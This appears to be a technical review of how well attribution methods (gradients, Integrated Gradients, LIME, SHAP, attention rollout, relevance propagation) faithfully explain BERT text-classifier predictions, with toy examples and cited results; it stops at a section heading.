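# The faithfulness of attribution explanations for BERT text classifiers

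## BERT classifiers, attribution scores and the meaning of faithfulness

BERT is a neural network for processing text that researchers at Google released in 2018. After further training on labelled examples, it can sort texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or harmless and abusive messages. Nobody can tell why it put a text in a particular class by inspecting its parameters, which number about 110 million in the smaller original version. Attribution methods try to explain the prediction by giving each word, or piece of a word, a score for how much it contributed. Software usually displays these scores as coloured highlighting over the text. The highlighting may look sensible even when it misrepresents what the network did, and researchers have argued since about 2019 over how to tell.

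### How BERT turns a text into a class

BERT reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, put a special classification token, CLS, at the start of every input. For tasks on sentence pairs, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they packed both sentences into one sequence with a separator token, SEP, between them. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. The embedding is the sum of three learned parts, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or the second sentence.

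Twelve layers, alike in structure but each with its own weights, then transform these vectors. Their design comes from the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The first block of a layer, self-attention, moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match, a softmax function turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one, and the token receives the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

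$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root stops the dot products from growing so large that the softmax hardly responds to small changes. Each layer runs twelve of these operations, called heads, side by side on vectors of 64 numbers, then joins their results and multiplies them by one more learned matrix. Every token can draw on every other, to its left or right and across the boundary between two sentences.

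The other block, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the vector back to 768. Each block is followed by a residual connection and a normalisation step, so the output is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). The residual connection adds the block's input to its result, and LayerNorm rescales the sum to a standard mean and spread. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "dull" contains information from the whole sentence, and the vectors at every other position contain some information from "dull". One therefore cannot find a token's contribution by looking at that token's final vector.

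Classification uses only C, the final vector at CLS. The classification head is a matrix W with one row per class. The product $CW^{T}$ gives one number per class, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For a two-class task, the head adds just 1,536 weights.

BERT acquires nearly everything else in pretraining, when it learns to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of tokens for this and replaced most of those with a special mask token. Fine-tuning, the further training on labelled examples of one task, then adjusts all the parameters together. Two details of this procedure matter for testing explanations. First, the mask token never appears during fine-tuning, so the finished classifier has not been trained to classify sentences with masked words. Second, the larger version of BERT was unstable on small datasets,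 so Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned it several times, with different data orders and different starting weights in the head, and kept the best run. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and two seeds can produce rather different classifiers from the same data.

BERT-type classifiers are still widely used alongside the far larger models that generate text. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) list uses that include retrieving documents, classifying text, recognizing names, detecting toxic prompts and routing queries, and note that many of these systems still run on the original BERT. Their announcement, *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), put its downloads from the model library Hugging Face at more than 68 million a month. Lower cost and faster processing explain much of this use. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*,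 Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-type models with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four benchmarks and found the small models competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) sorted survey answers at Walmart into 16 classes. Their BERT-type model processed 10,000 records in 12 minutes, compared with six hours for GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5 is now a very old model. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Seq vs Seq* by training encoders (models of BERT's kind) and text generators on the same data with the same recipe. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a generator with a billion on a standard sentence-pair task.

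ModernBERT, which Warner and colleagues proposed as a replacement for BERT, keeps the CLS and SEP tokens but changes much of the architecture. Its base version has 22 layers, accepts 8,192 tokens compared with BERT's 512, normalises before each block, and encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention step. In two out of three layers, a token can attend only within a window of 128 tokens. This makes no difference for a short review, but in a long document it limits the paths through which a distant word can influence CLS. Most of the evidence on attribution concerns the older design and may not apply to ModernBERT.

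### What an attribution score measures

A post hoc explanation is one computed after the model has been trained. Attribution is a narrow kind of post hoc explanation, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes as dividing the credit or blame for a single prediction among the features of the input. For a BERT classifier, the features are tokens, and each token gets one number, called its attribution score. Some papers call this score relevance, importance or saliency.

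Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" a 0.88 probability of being positive. An attribution method might score "superb" at +3.0, "dull" at −1.4, "but" at +0.4 and the other words at roughly zero (the figures are invented). Interpreting these scores requires knowing which output they refer to. It is always the output for one class, but it may be the logit, as in Sarpong and Commey, or the probability, as in Wu and Ong's *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021). With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. If removing a word shrinks the gap from 6 to 4, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982. If removing a word shrinks it from 2 to 0, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.50. The gap shrinks by 2 in both cases, but the probability changes about 25 times as much in the second. An influential word can therefore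 look negligible on the probability scale when the model is very confident.

The signs of attribution scores also cause confusion. Many methods first produce a score for each of the 768 numbers in a token's embedding, then reduce these scores to one. Adding them up preserves the sign. Wu and Ong instead discarded it by taking the length of the vector for gradient-based methods and the sum of absolute values for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the layers. A signed score shows whether a token pushed the model towards the class or away from it. Without the sign, the score shows only how strongly the output depended on the token. In the example, "dull" comes last in the signed ranking and second in the unsigned one. Deleting the top two tokens of the unsigned ranking therefore removes evidence both for and against the class, and the probability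 may barely change.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness, the distinction central to the debate. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

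An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a classifier's training reviews often ended in a numerical rating, so it learned to rely almost entirely on the number. Given "A wonderful film, 9/10", it predicts "positive", and an attribution method highlights "wonderful". Nearly every reader would accept that explanation, but changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" does not change the prediction, while changing the 9 to a 2 reverses it. A faithful explanation would have highlighted the 9 and exposed the defect. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with its explanation and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

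An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when they saw content words highlighted, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlighting would not reflect how the model worked.

An odd-looking explanation is just as hard to judge. When a method gives its highest score to "the", the model may depend on that word, or the score may be wrong. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) discusses this ambiguity. Wu and Ong chose to study sentiment analysis partly because people have strong intuitions about which words express sentiment. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, agreement with those intuitions is evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

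### Three assumptions behind the tests

Nobody can check an explanation directly against a network's reasoning process, so tests of faithfulness rely on proxies. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests then in use.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If it holds, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. The step from equal predictions to equal reasoning is doubtful, though. One program can add numbers by carrying digits and another by looking up the answers in a table, and a faithful method should explain them differently. Real classifiers also meet the condition of equal predictions only roughly, because two fine-tuning runs can have the same accuracy but make errors on different texts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026),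 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. The contradiction may be a fault in the attribution method, or it may correctly reflect a difference between the models.

The *prediction assumption* holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Explanations should therefore stay nearly the same when a small edit doesn't change the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is more useful for refuting a method than for confirming it, because one pair of inputs that fails this test is enough to refute the method, whereas confirming it would require checking an enormous number of pairs. Small edits are also harder to make to text than to images, where a pixel can be brightened slightly. The smallest possible edit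 to text swaps a whole token, which can change the meaning substantially, as when "really" replaces "barely".

Word-by-word highlighting depends on the *linearity assumption*, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg say in a footnote that they do not necessarily endorse it, and a two-word example shows why. Suppose the gap between the positive and the negative logit is 0 for an empty text, +3 for "good", −1 for "not" and −3 for "not good". Adding "good" to the empty text raises the gap by 3, but adding it after "not" lowers the gap by 2. The leave-one-out score of "good" in "not good", meaning the output with the word minus the output without it, is therefore −2, while the average of its two effects is +0.5. Both figures describe the model correctly, but they have opposite signs because the effect of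 "good" depends on its neighbour, which no single number can convey.

Because these assumptions are so strong, counterexamples are easy to find. An explanation only approximates what the model did, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected any method to fail a yes-or-no test of faithfulness. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, either for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its purpose. A method might work well for film reviews but badly for question answering.

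They left the exact measure to others. Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs and present its interpretable model in the same paper, have since proposed one. They define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions, such as masking a token. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the resulting change in the output to within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. This definition is easier to check than one based on a model's "reasoning process", but narrower, because it would not distinguish the program that adds from the one that looks up sums. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT does not meet the second condition when the intervention is masking a word.

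### Evidence without an answer key

No dataset contains the true explanations needed to check whether a method is right. Annotators can mark the words that justify a label, but their marks record why a person would choose that label, not why the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude such annotations from tests of faithfulness, arguing that an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes, where human reasons support a different answer. Experts cannot judge faithfulness by inspection either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

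Researchers have had to use several kinds of indirect evidence. Mathematical results establish which properties a method must have, or cannot have, whatever the data. Deletion tests remove or mask the tokens with the highest scores and measure how far the prediction falls. Comparisons between methods measure how often they pick out the same tokens for the same prediction. Other experiments alter the seed, the weights or the wording and test whether the scores change when they should and stay the same otherwise. A few researchers design experiments in which the right answer is known in advance. Kamp and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers on random labels, so that no token deserved a consistently high score. The most direct tests compare the scores with the model's internal computation by tracing or altering the vectors that carry information from each token to the output.

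## How gradient, removal and attention methods score each word

Two attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to small changes in a token's embedding. Removal methods delete or mask tokens and run the model again to measure how the output changes. Attention methods combine the attention weights from all layers and do not use the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation belongs to none of these families and uses its own formulas.

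A toy classifier with three words shows the differences. It reads "superb", "wonderful" and "witty", and sets $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ to 1 if the word is present and to 0 if it is absent. Its output is

$$f=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)+0.2\,x_3$$

Either "superb" or "wonderful" brings the first term to its maximum of 1, so the other word then adds nothing. "Witty" always adds 0.2, so a review with all three words gets an output of 1.2.

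### Gradients at the input

The simplest gradient method scores a token by the length of its gradient vector:

$$s_i=\lVert g_i\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_d g_{i,d}^{\,2}}\,,\qquad g_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token i, f is the output for one class, and $g_i$ holds 768 slopes, one for each number in the embedding. A forward pass computes the output and a backward pass computes the slopes for every token at once, so scoring the whole text takes two passes. The gradient norm measures only how fast the output could change if this token's embedding moved slightly in the direction with the most effect. Such a movement almost never ends at the embedding of another word, so the score describes the model's local sensitivity, not the effect of an edit a person could make.

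Gradient × input costs the same two passes but multiplies each slope by the number it belongs to:

$$s_i=g_i\cdot e_i=\sum_d g_{i,d}\,e_{i,d}$$

Gradient × input estimates how much the output would fall if a word's embedding shrank to zero while the gradient stayed constant. The estimate is exact for a linear model, but in a neural network the gradient changes as the embedding shrinks, sometimes drastically.

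In the toy classifier, $x_1+x_2$ equals 2, which is past the point where the minimum levels off, so the slopes are 0, 0 and 0.2. Since all three inputs equal 1, both methods give the scores (0, 0, 0.2). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a function of the same shape to show the weakness of gradients. The function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level, so its slope at an input of 2 is zero even though its output there is 1 higher than at an input of 0.

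### From 768 numbers to one score

How a token's 768 scores are combined can change the ranking. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and token A scored +3, −3 and +0.1 while token B scored +0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. Adding the scores gives 0.1 for A and 1.5 for B, so B ranks higher. Taking the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares, gives about 4.2 for A and 0.9 for B, so A ranks higher.

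For gradient × input, the sum over a token's embedding dimensions is the predicted net change in the output. Opposite contributions should cancel because the embedding enters the model whole. However, a token whose dimensions have strong effects can look irrelevant if those effects balance. Using the L2 norm instead reveals such a token but loses the sign, and the scores no longer add up to a change in the output.

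The norm is a more natural way to summarize the raw gradient than the sum or average of its slopes. The sum and average measure how the classifier's score changes when all 768 numbers in the word's embedding rise by the same amount, a change that has no particular meaning for the word.

How a gradient is reduced to a single score per word greatly affects the results. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted special tokens that determined the class in part of the training data, then measured what share of these tokens each method ranked at the top. For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient found at least 87% in every test, while the mean of the same gradient found between 34% and 46%. The summed form of gradient × input found only 29% to 59%, even though its scores have a clear meaning.

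Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, also found that the L2 norm worked better than the mean. On BERT, gradient × input was rated 0.68 to 0.80 overall with the norm and 0.31 to 0.43 with the mean. On long film reviews, the mean version did worse than random scores. They suspected that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. However, their rating combines five properties, including agreement with human annotators, so it measures more than faithfulness.

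### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to get around flat regions. The method starts from a baseline input b, which stands for absent information, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and collects the slopes along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,d}=(e_{i,d}-b_{i,d})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(e-b)\big)}{\partial e_{i,d}}\,d\alpha$$

In this formula, e without an index means the embeddings of the whole text, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. Adding the results over d gives one score per token. The scores sum to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. This is because the output's slope along the path is the sum of its slopes with respect to each input, each multiplied by that input's change from baseline to text. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating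 the slope along the path gives the total change in the output.

With a baseline of zero, the toy classifier's three inputs all equal α as it rises from 0 to 1, so $x_1+x_2=2\alpha$ reaches 1 at the halfway point. "Superb" and "wonderful" each have a slope of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each scores 0.5. "Witty" has a slope of 0.2 throughout, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) and add up to 1.2, as completeness requires. The sharp corner at the halfway point is not a problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn showed in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that a network with such corners gets the same scores as smooth approximations to it.

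A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to check that the scores add up to roughly the correct value and to use more points if they don't.

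That check cannot show whether the method has divided the total sensibly. If "superb" rises from 0 to 1 first, then "wonderful", then "witty", the scores are (1, 0, 0.2), which also add up to 1.2. Sarpong and Commey note that, in general, the endpoints of a path fix the total, while the route determines each feature's share. The straight line has the advantage of treating interchangeable words alike. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that no other single path always does so. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They offer four new sets of conditions that single out Integrated Gradients within a stated class of methods.

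### The choice of baseline input

An Integrated Gradients score is relative to a baseline, so a different baseline can give different scores. Suppose the toy classifier's baseline were (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of zero. The first term equals 1 at that baseline and stays at 1 along the path to the full review. "Witty" now scores 0.2, but "superb" and "wonderful" score 0 because the baseline already counts as praise, which hides the contribution of the praise in the text.

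BERT has no obvious neutral input to use as a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero. For text they used all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, but their language models were of older types than BERT. When Integrated Gradients produced no discernible pattern in a question-answering experiment, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) attributed this mainly to the zero baseline and called the choice of a better one an open issue.

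Two ready-made alternatives are the padding token, which fills up short inputs, and the mask token from pretraining. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token on the grounds that the padding embedding is untrained and could lie close to a meaningful word, whereas training has taught the model to put the mask in place of any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token, but suggests nearly the opposite reason, that training may have altered the padding embedding. It reports that for inputs of 25 to 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.05 to 0.08 when every token was a mask and 0.69 to 1.12 when every token was padding. For a single token, both outputs were about 1.4, so the mask was nearly neutral only in longer texts.

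Madsen and colleagues use the mask token as the baseline for their own model because its training included many masked inputs. This choice is harder to justify for a fine-tuned BERT, whose inputs last contained masks during pretraining. Experiments by Bastings and colleagues suggest that no baseline is reliable in every setting. On long film reviews with one planted token, Integrated Gradients ranked that token first in 99% of cases with a mask baseline, 59% with zeros and 28% with padding. On short sentences, padding did best at 79%, compared with 71% for the mask and 29% for zeros. With zeros, Integrated Gradients did no better on BERT than gradient × input in any of the tests, even with 1,000 steps.

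Integrated gradients also requires a choice of baseline for the special tokens. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps CLS, SEP and padding unchanged in the baseline. Because these tokens are the same in the baseline and the input, they score exactly zero, and the method attributes the whole change in the output to the words.

### Removing one word at a time

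In symbols, the leave-one-out score of token i is

$$s_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token i. A text of n tokens needs n + 1 forward passes and no gradients. "Without" can mean several things. Deleting the token moves every later token to a new position, while putting a mask in its place keeps the length. Atanasova and colleagues replaced the token with zeros, and called the method occlusion.

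Removing either "superb" or "wonderful" from the toy review leaves the other, so the first term stays at 1 and the removed word scores 0. Removing "witty" lowers the output by 0.2, so leave-one-out gives (0, 0, 0.2). Gradient × input gives the same scores, but its zeros come from a flat slope at one point rather than from the remaining word.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* uses a separate baseline for each word, with only that word masked, and integrates from there to the full text. Since nothing else changes, the word's 768 scores add up, by completeness, to its leave-one-out score with masking, apart from numerical error and any later rescaling. The method avoids blanking the entire text but needs a full set of integration steps for every word.

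### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes many words at once and looks for a simple rule that fits the results. It makes hundreds of copies of the text, each with a random selection of tokens masked or deleted, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs by choosing the weights w that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

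where $z_i$ is 1 if copy z keeps token i and 0 otherwise, and $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The score of token i is $w_i$. It answers the question of which linear formula best imitates the classifier on partly masked versions of this text.

Each copy requires one forward pass. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) used 1,000 copies. Bastings and colleagues found a clear improvement from 100 copies to 1,000, but little from 1,000 to 3,000. They also found that BERT's token for unknown words mostly worked better as a replacement than the mask token. They suspected this was because fine-tuning also trains the unknown-word token.

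The weighting $\pi$ can determine LIME's scores. The toy review has eight versions, from all words to none. If they all count equally, the score for "superb" is the average of its effect across versions, and that effect is 1 without "wonderful" and 0 with it. LIME then gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). If almost all the weight is on the full text and the versions with one word missing, the scores approach (0, 0, 0.2), the leave-one-out result.

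### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among players. Imagine adding the words of a text one by one, in random order, to a baseline with no words. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it arrives:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big]$$

N is the set of all n tokens, f(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are present, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those tokens arrive before i. The scores satisfy completeness, as those from Integrated Gradients do.

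The three words of the toy review can be added in six orders. "Superb" adds 1 to the score in the three orders where it comes before "wonderful", and nothing in the other three. Its Shapley value is the average, 3/6 = 0.5, and "wonderful" has the same value. "Witty" adds 0.2 in every order, so its value is 0.2.

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of tokens, which is $2^n$ forward passes, or more than a million for 20 tokens. Practical methods approximate. Atanasova and colleagues averaged over a fixed number of random perturbations. KernelSHAP, one of the methods that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017 under the name SHAP, solves the same kind of regression as LIME, but with the weights

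$$\pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where |z| is the number of tokens kept. Copies that keep almost everything or almost nothing count most. The formula would give infinite weight to the full and the empty text, so KernelSHAP makes its linear formula match the classifier exactly on those two. With every subset included, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. With a sample, it costs one forward pass per copy, as LIME does.

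GradientSHAP is closer to Integrated Gradients. It draws random baselines from the data and random points on the lines between them and the text. It then multiplies the slope at each point by the distance between the text and the baseline, and averages the results. Each draw takes two passes. DeepSHAP adapts DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences backwards through the network. Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as an empirical heuristic for complex architectures, which include BERT.

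All these methods need a way to represent an absent word. Replacing it with a mask or padding ignores the rest of the text, whereas a conditional Shapley value averages over the words that could plausibly appear there. In "New York", the word "New" makes "York" easy to guess, so hiding "York" would change the conditional average very little, while masking it could change the output considerably. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which version to prefer. The conditional version stays close to realistic inputs, but it requires estimates of which words go together and can confuse association with influence. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that ordinary Shapley values may depend on combinations unlike any in the model's training data.

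### Multiplying attention weights

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, requires no removal and no gradient. In each layer it averages the attention matrices of the heads, then adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection. It multiplies the results across BERT's twelve layers:

$$R=\hat A^{(12)}\hat A^{(11)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)},\qquad \hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(\bar A^{(l)}+I\big)$$

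The score of token i is the entry of R in the row for CLS and the column for i. If "superb" makes up 0.5 of "acting" in one layer and "acting" makes up 0.4 of CLS in the next, that route contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the matrix product adds up all such routes. Neely and colleagues state the underlying assumption that attention weights alone determine how the tokens mix. Rollout computes how much of each token the final CLS vector would contain if that were true.

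Layerwise Attention Tracing works backwards from a single unit of score. Wu and Ong pass it down through the layers in proportion to the attention weights:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\sum_h A^{(h)}_{ji}\,R_j^{(h)}$$

Position j passes this amount to position i, where h indexes the heads. A token's score in the layer below is the sum of the amounts it receives from all positions. Wu and Ong omit the residual connections for simplicity. If all heads carry equal shares, the calculation is the same as rollout without the identity matrix.

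Each method takes one forward pass but does not use the classification head, so its scores are the same for "positive" as for "negative" and cannot have a sign. The scores also ignore the value vectors that the attention weights multiply, so a token can receive heavy attention while its value vector contributes almost nothing. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights can count as explanations at all.

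### Opposite rankings from correct calculations

The table lists the computation each method needs for a 20-token text and its scores for the toy review. Attention methods have no scores for the review because the toy classifier has no attention weights.

| Method | Passes for 20 tokens | "Superb", "wonderful", "witty" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0, 0.2 |
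| Leave-one-out | 21 forward | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline, 100 steps | 100 forward, 100 backward | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 forward | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 |
| LIME, 1,000 copies | 1,000 forward | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 with equal weighting; near 0, 0, 0.2 with very local weighting |
| Attention rollout, Layerwise Attention Tracing | 1 forward | none |

Leave-one-out ranks "witty" as the most important word, while Shapley values rank it as the least important. Both calculations are correct. Removing "superb" alone leaves the output at 1.2, and removing both "superb" and "wonderful" lowers it to 0.2, but leave-one-out removes only one word at a time. It therefore shows which single cut would change the output, but is badly misleading about where the high output came from, because the two words responsible for most of it score zero. Real reviews often repeat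 their praise or criticism, so the problem also occurs outside toy examples.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree in this case but can differ. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to $x_1$. Because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the whole path, the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is always zero. Shapley values switch each input fully on or off, and since the output is 0 unless both are on, each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either result.

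## Mathematical results on relevance propagation and the limits of attribution

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score for one class and divides it among the neurons of the last layer. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons in the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the tokens. The relevance that reaches a token is its attribution score, which can be positive or negative. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, but its scores depend on the rules for dividing relevance. The original rules do not fit the attention and normalisation steps of a transformer, and researchers have adapted them in several ways that give different scores for the same BERT prediction.

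### The sharing rule for a linear layer

Suppose neuron j adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, $z_j=\sum_i x_i w_{ij}+b_j$, and has received relevance $R_j$ from the layer above. The basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it contributed to the sum:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

If there is no bias, the contributions $x_i w_{ij}$ add up to $z_j$, so the fractions add up to 1 and the layer below receives exactly $R_j$. Applying the rule throughout the network keeps the total relevance in every layer equal to the output logit. This property, called conservation, is a layer-by-layer version of the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

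A neuron with input contributions of +3 and −1 and no bias has an output of 2. If its relevance is also 2, the inputs receive +3 and −1. Adding a bias of 0.5 raises both the output and the relevance to 2.5, but the inputs still receive +3 and −1, and the remaining 0.5 stays with the bias. The token scores of a real network therefore rarely add up exactly to the logit. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, follow Bach and colleagues in treating the bias as an extra neuron, and so count its share as preserved. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest setting all biases to zero to check the software, because the scores should then add up to the logit.

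An activation function that acts on one number at a time has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through it unchanged.

For a purely linear classifier, LRP gives each feature the score $x_i w_i$, which is also how much the output changes when that feature is set to zero. Even these exact scores can mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Suppose a classifier computes $x_1-x_2$, where $x_1$ contains a useful signal plus noise and $x_2$ contains only the same noise. The classifier needs $x_2$ to cancel the noise, so $x_2$ gets a nonzero score even though it has no statistical association with the class by itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats such scores as a defect of LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. But these scores are faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the model uses $x_2$.

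### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of +3 and −2.9, the neuron's output is only 0.1. If it has received a relevance of 2, its inputs get +60 and −58. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

With ε = 0.1, the shares fall to +30 and −29, and half of the relevance disappears. In practice ε is usually far smaller, so it prevents division by zero but does little to reduce large scores that cancel each other.

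The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj})^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

The plus sign keeps only positive contributions and the minus sign only negative ones. If a neuron has both kinds, the condition α − β = 1 ensures conservation. In the example, setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives shares of +4 and −2, whereas α = 1 and β = 0 gives +2 and 0. The second choice is very stable, but it discards all the evidence against the output. Arras and colleagues report that the epsilon rule works well for text, while other rules suit convolutional image networks better.

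### Where gradient × input loses the total

One early use of LRP in a transformer, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), measured the relevance of attention heads and stopped before the input tokens. Tracing relevance all the way to the tokens requires a rule for every operation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, looked for the operations that cause trouble by rewriting gradient × input as a form of LRP. If y is the output of some component, x its input and f the network's output, the chain rule gives

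$$R(x_i)=x_i\sum_j\frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

One can then check each component separately by comparing the total relevance before and after it. LayerNorm, the normalisation step, fails badly:

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here ε is a tiny constant inside LayerNorm that prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the relevance gets through, because doubling or halving a vector leaves LayerNorm's output almost unchanged. The slope towards a vector of zeros, which gradient × input relies on, is therefore almost zero at the starting point. Individual numbers in the vector can still have large scores, but the positive and negative ones cancel. This may be one reason why the summed form of gradient × input found so few of the planted tokens in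 Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT.

Attention causes a different error. The output of a head is a weighted average of its inputs, $y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}x_i$, but the weights $p_{ij}$ also depend on the inputs. The gradient counts both effects. When the inputs and the matching scores $q_{ij}$ that determine the weights both average zero, Ali and colleagues show that

$$\sum_i R(x_i)+\sum_j R(x'_j)=\sum_j R(y_j)+2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^{T}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

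where $x'_j$ are the tokens that supply the queries. The last term is the error. It disappears if the matching scores have no covariance with the token vectors, which is unlikely because the model computes the scores from those vectors. Some heads therefore get too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

### Holding attention and normalisation fixed

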